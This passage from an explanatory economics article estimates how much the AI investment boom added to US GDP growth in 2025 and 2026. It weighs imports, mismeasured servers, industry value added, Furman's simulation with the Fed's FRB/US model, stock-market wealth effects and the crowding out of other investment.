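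Large technology companies make much of their capital investment abroad. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that more than half of the company's planned $80 billion for the fiscal year ending in June 2025 would go to the United States, so nearly half could go elsewhere. If the other companies split their spending similarly, the increase within the United States is closer to 0.2 percent of GDP, and much of that pays for imported servers.

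These companies also buy things that have nothing to do with AI. Soto and colleagues report that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025, because the company also owns many warehouses. New spending leans more toward AI, and Amazon's chief executive said that the "vast majority" of more than $100 billion in 2025 would go to AI. The $275 billion also includes spending by Tesla, which builds car factories. Capex includes land too, which GDP leaves out because buying land only changes who owns it.

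Leasing causes an error in the other direction. When Microsoft rents a data center from a smaller developer, the developer's spending on the building adds to GDP but doesn't appear in Microsoft's purchases of property and equipment. Large technology companies are leasing more of their capacity, so their capex may increasingly understate how much the industry is building.

### Servers and chips that GDP may miss

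GDP doesn't separately count intermediate inputs, the goods and services that businesses use up to make something else, because the price of the final product already includes them. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may misclassify some AI servers as intermediate inputs instead of long-lived equipment. Misclassifying an imported server would make measured GDP too low, because the BEA would subtract a $3 million rack as an import without adding $3 million to investment. Servers that companies assemble themselves from imported chips could cause the same problem.

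Goldman Sachs has published the largest estimate of what the official statistics miss. Its research note, as described by Lichtenberg, says spending on AI infrastructure has risen by $400 billion since 2022. Goldman's economists estimate that AI has added $160 billion to "true GDP", or about 0.7 percent of GDP, while the official figures include $45 billion, or 0.2 percent.

The economists' explanation, that official GDP treats chips as intermediate inputs, can't account for the whole gap. The price of a server includes its chips, so they enter GDP when a data center buys it. The gap can last only if the BEA never records some of the value in a final sale, such as the value of servers that companies build for themselves, or Nvidia's design income if it doesn't appear in exports. Goldman's higher figure, about 0.3 points a year, would be about 14 percent of growth in 2025, compared with 5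 percent on the official figures. Both use averages since 2022, so they probably understate AI's contribution in a year when investment accelerated.

### Counting output by industry

Counting by industry, Carpinelli and colleagues estimated that technology accounted for about 40 percent of first-half growth, compared with 28 percent for investment net of imports. They added up each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other businesses. Technology contributed 0.69 percentage points to second-quarter growth, with 0.38 from computer systems design, 0.17 from computer and electronics manufacturing, and 0.14 from data processing and related information services.

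The industry figures are higher mainly because they include the services that data centers sell, as well as American manufacturing. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, including its share of the building and cooling. Cloud companies rent out an equivalent rack for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year and spend about $0.2 million running it. Because the hardware is mostly imported, installing a rack adds little to GDP, but renting it out can add more than $6 million a year.

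How much of that is new GDP depends on the customer. A foreign company's payment adds to exports, and a household's subscription adds to consumption. But if a car company rents the rack, the cloud company's value added rises and the car company's falls by the same amount, unless the car company uses the computing to produce more. Value added in three industries can therefore grow by more than those industries add to total GDP.

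The count covers much more than AI, but it leaves out software publishers and construction companies, so it isn't an upper limit on AI's contribution. Trade data suggest that sales of AI services abroad were still too small to matter much. Exports of computer services, which include cloud services, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 11 percent from a year earlier. The increase of about $8 billion is 0.03 percent of GDP.

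### Why AI output can grow by 2,000 percent without showing up in GDP

Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure AI production directly. They estimated how much electricity US data centers use for AI, converted it into hours of chip use, and valued those hours at rental prices. On this measure, spending on AI computing grew by 142 percent in 2025, to $219 billion.

They then adjusted for quality. For the answers that AI models produce, they tracked the lowest price at each level of performance on standard tests. Prices per word fragment fell by 97 percent a year, but models also gave longer answers, so the effective price fell by 94 percent. A dollar bought about 16 times as much as it had a year earlier. Spending also rose 2.4-fold, so the quantity of answers rose about 39-fold (2.4 × 16). Output from training rose about ninefold. Combined, the two grew by 2,271 percent in 2025.

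GDP rises much less than AI output, partly because most AI output is an intermediate input. Suppose a law firm spends $1,000 on AI in each of two years and gets 16 times as many contract summaries in the second. If it sells the same legal work at the same price, GDP doesn't change. GDP would rise if the firm used the extra summaries to take on more clients.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if every quality improvement had passed straight into final goods, real GDP growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher, or roughly three times the official rate. They call this an upper bound. Better test scores don't always make a model more useful, and someone who asks a simple question gains little from a more capable model. Official price indexes also adjust for quality much more cautiously. Even for semiconductors, a price drop of 20 to 30 percent a year is unusual.

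Computer chips followed a similar pattern for decades. They improved enormously, but their prices fell so fast that the industry's share of GDP stayed small. Korinek and McKelvey expect mismeasurement to become a bigger problem if AI starts to replace workers on a large scale, but they don't claim that it materially changes GDP figures today.

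## What growth would have been without the AI boom

The estimates so far add up spending or output and show which parts grew. Subtracting AI from the total doesn't show how much the economy would have grown without it, because households, companies and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) would have acted differently. Economists call an estimate of that alternative economy a counterfactual.

Suppose GDP grows by $500 billion in a year and AI investment, all of it domestic, grows by $200 billion. AI investment then accounts for 40 percent of growth. But if the data centers used electricians and loans that would otherwise have gone into $80 billion of apartments, GDP would have grown by $380 billion without AI. The boom then caused $120 billion of growth, or 24 percent. If the electricians would otherwise have been out of work, and spending from their wages added another $40 billion of output in shops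 and restaurants, the boom caused $240 billion, or 48 percent.

Writers often move from figures on measured investment to claims about what GDP would have been without AI. An IMF article (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment and software grew by 16.5 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2025, then adds, "Stripped of AI, GDP would have been markedly weaker." Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, estimate that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was about 0.5 percentage points larger than if technology-related investment had followed its 2011–2022 trend. Their estimate specifies an alternative path only for that investment, not for the rest of the economy.

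### Furman's "about half"

Furman never presented his 92 percent as a counterfactual. According to Lichtenberg, he thought that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, leading to more growth in other sectors. His very rough guess was that this extra growth would have made up for half of what the boom added.

The economy grew 1.6 percent in the first half of 2025, and 92 percent of that is about 1.5 points. Without the AI boom, growth would have been 0.1 percent if other sectors had offset none of the loss. If they had offset half of it, growth would have been a little over 0.8 percent, and the boom's share of growth would be 46 percent. Applying the same 50 percent offset to the 66 percent share based on the BEA's own contribution figures gives a share of 33 percent and growth of about 1.1 percent without AI.

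In the Buyside Digest interview a few weeks later, Furman again attributed roughly half of growth to AI, but for different reasons. He weighed imported chips and the extra real estate investment that lower interest rates would have brought, which reduce AI's contribution, against consumer spending that came from the strong stock market, which raises it. Both estimates are judgments, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right. In Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, subtracting imports alone lowers AI's share of growth in the first half of 2025 to 28 percent. For the share to return to half, spending from stock market gains would have to add about 0.35 percentage points more to growth than AI took away by displacing other activity.

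The electricity part of the argument is weak for 2025. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) found that data centers raise local electricity prices, but only after a delay. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites a study that found data centers slightly lowered average retail rates nationwide between 2015 and 2024 because their steady demand spread the grid's fixed costs over more usage.

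Interest rates matter more, but they also work slowly. The Fed was already cutting rates in the autumn of 2025, so only the additional cuts it would have made without the boom matter here. Spending on data centers began to exceed its trend only in mid-2024, so lower rates seem unlikely to have produced enough new housing by early 2025 to replace half of that spending.

### A simulation with the Fed's model

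In November 2026, Furman estimated what growth would have been without the AI boom using FRB/US, a model that Fed staff have used for forecasting and policy analysis since 1996. It has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. About 60 of them use estimates based on decades of data.

He started with the amount by which spending on computers, communications equipment and data center construction exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending began in mid-2024 and reached 1.3 percent of GDP by the third quarter of 2026. He then assumed that 75 percent of it went to imports, which leaves about 0.3 percent of GDP in domestic production.

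In the model, workers and suppliers spend their additional income from that production, which raises GDP further. The Fed follows its usual rule, raising interest rates gradually when inflation is high or output exceeds what the economy can sustain. Higher rates reduce housing and other investment that depends on borrowing. Furman points out that the economy was already at what the Fed considers full employment, with inflation above target, so the Fed had reason to offset much of the extra demand.

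In a second simulation, he added the rise in share prices that came with the boom. The results below are differences from an economy without the boom.

| | GDP | Unemployment rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Buildout alone, third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 |
| Buildout and stock market gains, third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 |
| Buildout alone, steady at 1.6% of GDP, end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 |
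| Buildout alone, growing by a further 0.5% of GDP a year, end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 |

The buildout's effect on GDP is about the same size as the domestic spending that went into the model, so the extra spending by workers and suppliers must have roughly offset the drag from higher interest rates. Furman attributes the small effect almost entirely to imports.

These percentages describe the level of GDP, so they can't be divided by 2025 growth to get a share. The 0.3 percent increase in GDP by the third quarter of 2026 had accumulated since mid-2024. Spread evenly over those two and a quarter years, it is about 0.13 percentage points of growth a year. The 0.6 percent increase works out to a little under 0.3 points a year, if the stock market's effect built up over the same period.

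The buildout grew unevenly, so 2025 needs its own estimate. Brandsaas and colleagues projected that data center investment would rise by about 0.4 percent of GDP that year. Furman's import share implies that a quarter of that increase, or 0.1 percent of GDP, was domestic. If the knock-on effects cancelled out in 2025 as well, the buildout caused about 5 percent of the year's growth. Subtracting imports from spending on computers and data center buildings gives a similar figure, 3 percent.

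The simulation leaves out software, so its 5 percent result isn't a correction of the 92 percent figure. Including the software investment that was for AI would raise the result.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed import share. Furman assumed that 90 percent of computers and 80 percent of communications equipment were imported. The figure for computers matches the share that Fiori and colleagues report for high-tech equipment, but Furman notes that the trade data suggest an even higher overall import share. Raising that share from 75 to 85 percent would reduce the domestic part of the buildout from about 0.33 to 0.2 percent of GDP.

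People in the simulation also form expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't anticipate economic change based on what AI models can do. If households or companies were already spending in anticipation of higher incomes, the boom raised demand by more than the simulation shows. Investors with the same expectations could also have pushed up long-term interest rates early, which would have reduced demand.

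The simulation also leaves out any productivity gains from using AI, though this is probably a small omission for 2025. Carollo and colleagues find little effect on aggregate productivity so far and think the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly predates generative AI. Furman himself calls FRB/US "just one model, not the definitive truth."

### Rising share prices and consumer spending

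When share prices rise, people who own shares tend to spend part of the gain. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually express it in cents of spending per dollar of wealth.

Pantheon Macroeconomics estimated in October 2025 that AI investment, net of imports, had added 0.3 percentage points to annualized GDP growth in the first half of the year, and that the wealth effect from technology stocks had probably added about as much. Together the two effects come to 0.6 points, or about 38 percent of first-half growth, without subtracting anything for activity that AI displaced.

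ING's similar-looking figure for 2026 is an addition to the level of GDP, not to its growth rate. Knightley calculated that household financial assets had grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Assuming that households spend 1.5 cents of each additional dollar, he estimated about $500 billion of extra spending over three and a half years, or $144 billion a year (0.44 percent of GDP). If spending stays $144 billion a year higher than it would otherwise have been, GDP is larger but grows no faster.

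Knightley's use of the 1.5 cents is also a problem because he treats it as a one-time amount spread over the whole period, whereas economists normally mean that a dollar of wealth raises spending by that much every year. *An Overview of the Macroeconomics of AI in the U.S.*, by Josh Bivens of the left-leaning Economic Policy Institute, treats the effect as annual. It calculates that a $10 trillion fall in share values, at 2 cents per dollar, would lower consumer spending by $200 billion, or 0.65 percent of GDP.

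On that reading, Knightley's $33 trillion raises spending by about $500 billion a year by mid-2026. Spread over three and a half years, that increase would have added around 0.4 points a year to growth. But this estimate attributes every gain in household financial assets to AI. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the increase in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT's release. Using that share as a rough measure of AI's part reduces the effect to a little under 0.2 points a year, somewhat below Pantheon's estimate for early 2025.

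How much households spend from each extra dollar of wealth is also uncertain. Knightley chose a low figure because most of the gains went to the richest fifth of households, who spend 0.8 cents of each extra dollar, compared with 7.5 cents for everyone else. Mitra and Rapach (2026), in the Atlanta Fed paper *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, found that the response of total consumption to stock market wealth has strengthened over time. Both could be right, because if households own far more stock than they used to, a 10 percent rise in share prices can move consumption more even though each dollar of gains moves it less.

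The economist Byron Gangnes of the University of Hawaiʻi also combined investment and wealth, and found a larger effect than Furman did. He estimated that growth in the year ending in 2026 would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point weaker without AI investment and stock gains, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). Furman's 0.6 percent accumulated over a longer period. Gangnes put the extra consumer spending from AI-related stock gains since late 2022 at $255 billion to $509 billion, so the range in his growth estimate partly reflects the same uncertainty about wealth. Like Furman, he doesn't think the economy would have been in recession without the boom.

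### Whether AI displaced other investment

Investment outside AI has been weak. Furman finds that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centers fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that data center investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's release, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. Furman also reports that business investment has reached its highest share of GDP since 1982. McKinsey may find no increase because its period ends in late 2025 or because it measures a different category of investment.

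Other investment fell by 0.7 percent of GDP, while above-trend data center spending on domestic production was only about 0.3 percent of GDP. If AI had caused the whole decline, and most of the lost investment would have been domestic, the buildout would have made GDP smaller. Its net effect therefore depends on how much of the decline AI caused.

Knightley says that technology spending "effectively cannibalised" other business investment, which fell year over year for six consecutive quarters starting in late 2024. Apollo's *AI’s Insensitivity to Interest Rates Is a Problem for the Fed* argues that AI is draining capital, power and labor from housing and car manufacturing. The timing fits these claims, but the growth in AI spending and the weakness in other sectors could have separate causes.

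Goldman Sachs economists Jessica Rindels and David Mericle found that borrowing by large technology companies had raised other companies' borrowing costs by only 0.05 percentage points, according to Axios' *Quantifying the AI boom crowding-out effect* (2026). This may have reduced non-AI investment by $10 billion. A decline of 0.7 percent of GDP is about $230 billion a year, so higher borrowing costs would explain less than a twentieth of it.

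They found stronger signs of competition in construction. Gross margins on data centers are more than twice those on non-technology projects, and the higher margins draw workers and equipment away from other buildings. Companies may also be cutting spending on other software to pay for AI services, although that mostly shifts spending from one part of GDP to another.

Goldman's 0.05-point estimate covers the effect of AI companies' debt on corporate borrowing costs, but it doesn't seem to cover the Fed keeping its own rate higher because of the boom. In Fortune (2025), Neil Dutta of Renaissance Macro argued that AI announcements push up share prices and that the rally "keeps rates elevated", which hurts homebuilders. Furman's simulation already includes this kind of displacement, so subtracting the weakness in housing from his result would count some of it twice.

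Interest rates could also have held back investment for reasons unrelated to AI. Econbrowser's *Interest Sensitive and Insensitive Investment and the Two Speed Economy* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn, shows that business investment outside AI-related categories was below its recent peak while long-term interest rates remained high. AI investment kept growing despite these rates, partly because large technology companies could pay for much of it from profits.

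Tariffs could also have made the decline worse, but they can't explain why it began in late 2024, before the Trump administration imposed them. Pantheon's figures in Fortune (2026) show investment in computers and communications equipment up 61 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025 and other equipment down 17 percent, a drop it called "worryingly broad-based". Companies that had rushed to buy equipment before the tariffs would have needed less of it later in the year. Bivens also blames uncertainty over trade policy, deportations and upward pressure on interest rates from the 2025 tax and spending law.

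Spending on factory construction fell 22 percent over the year before Furman's analysis, compared with 13 percent for offices and warehouses. Factory building had surged after the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion for semiconductor manufacturing and research. Those projects would have wound down even without the AI boom, and Knightley attributes the fall in technology construction outside data centers to the end of that program.
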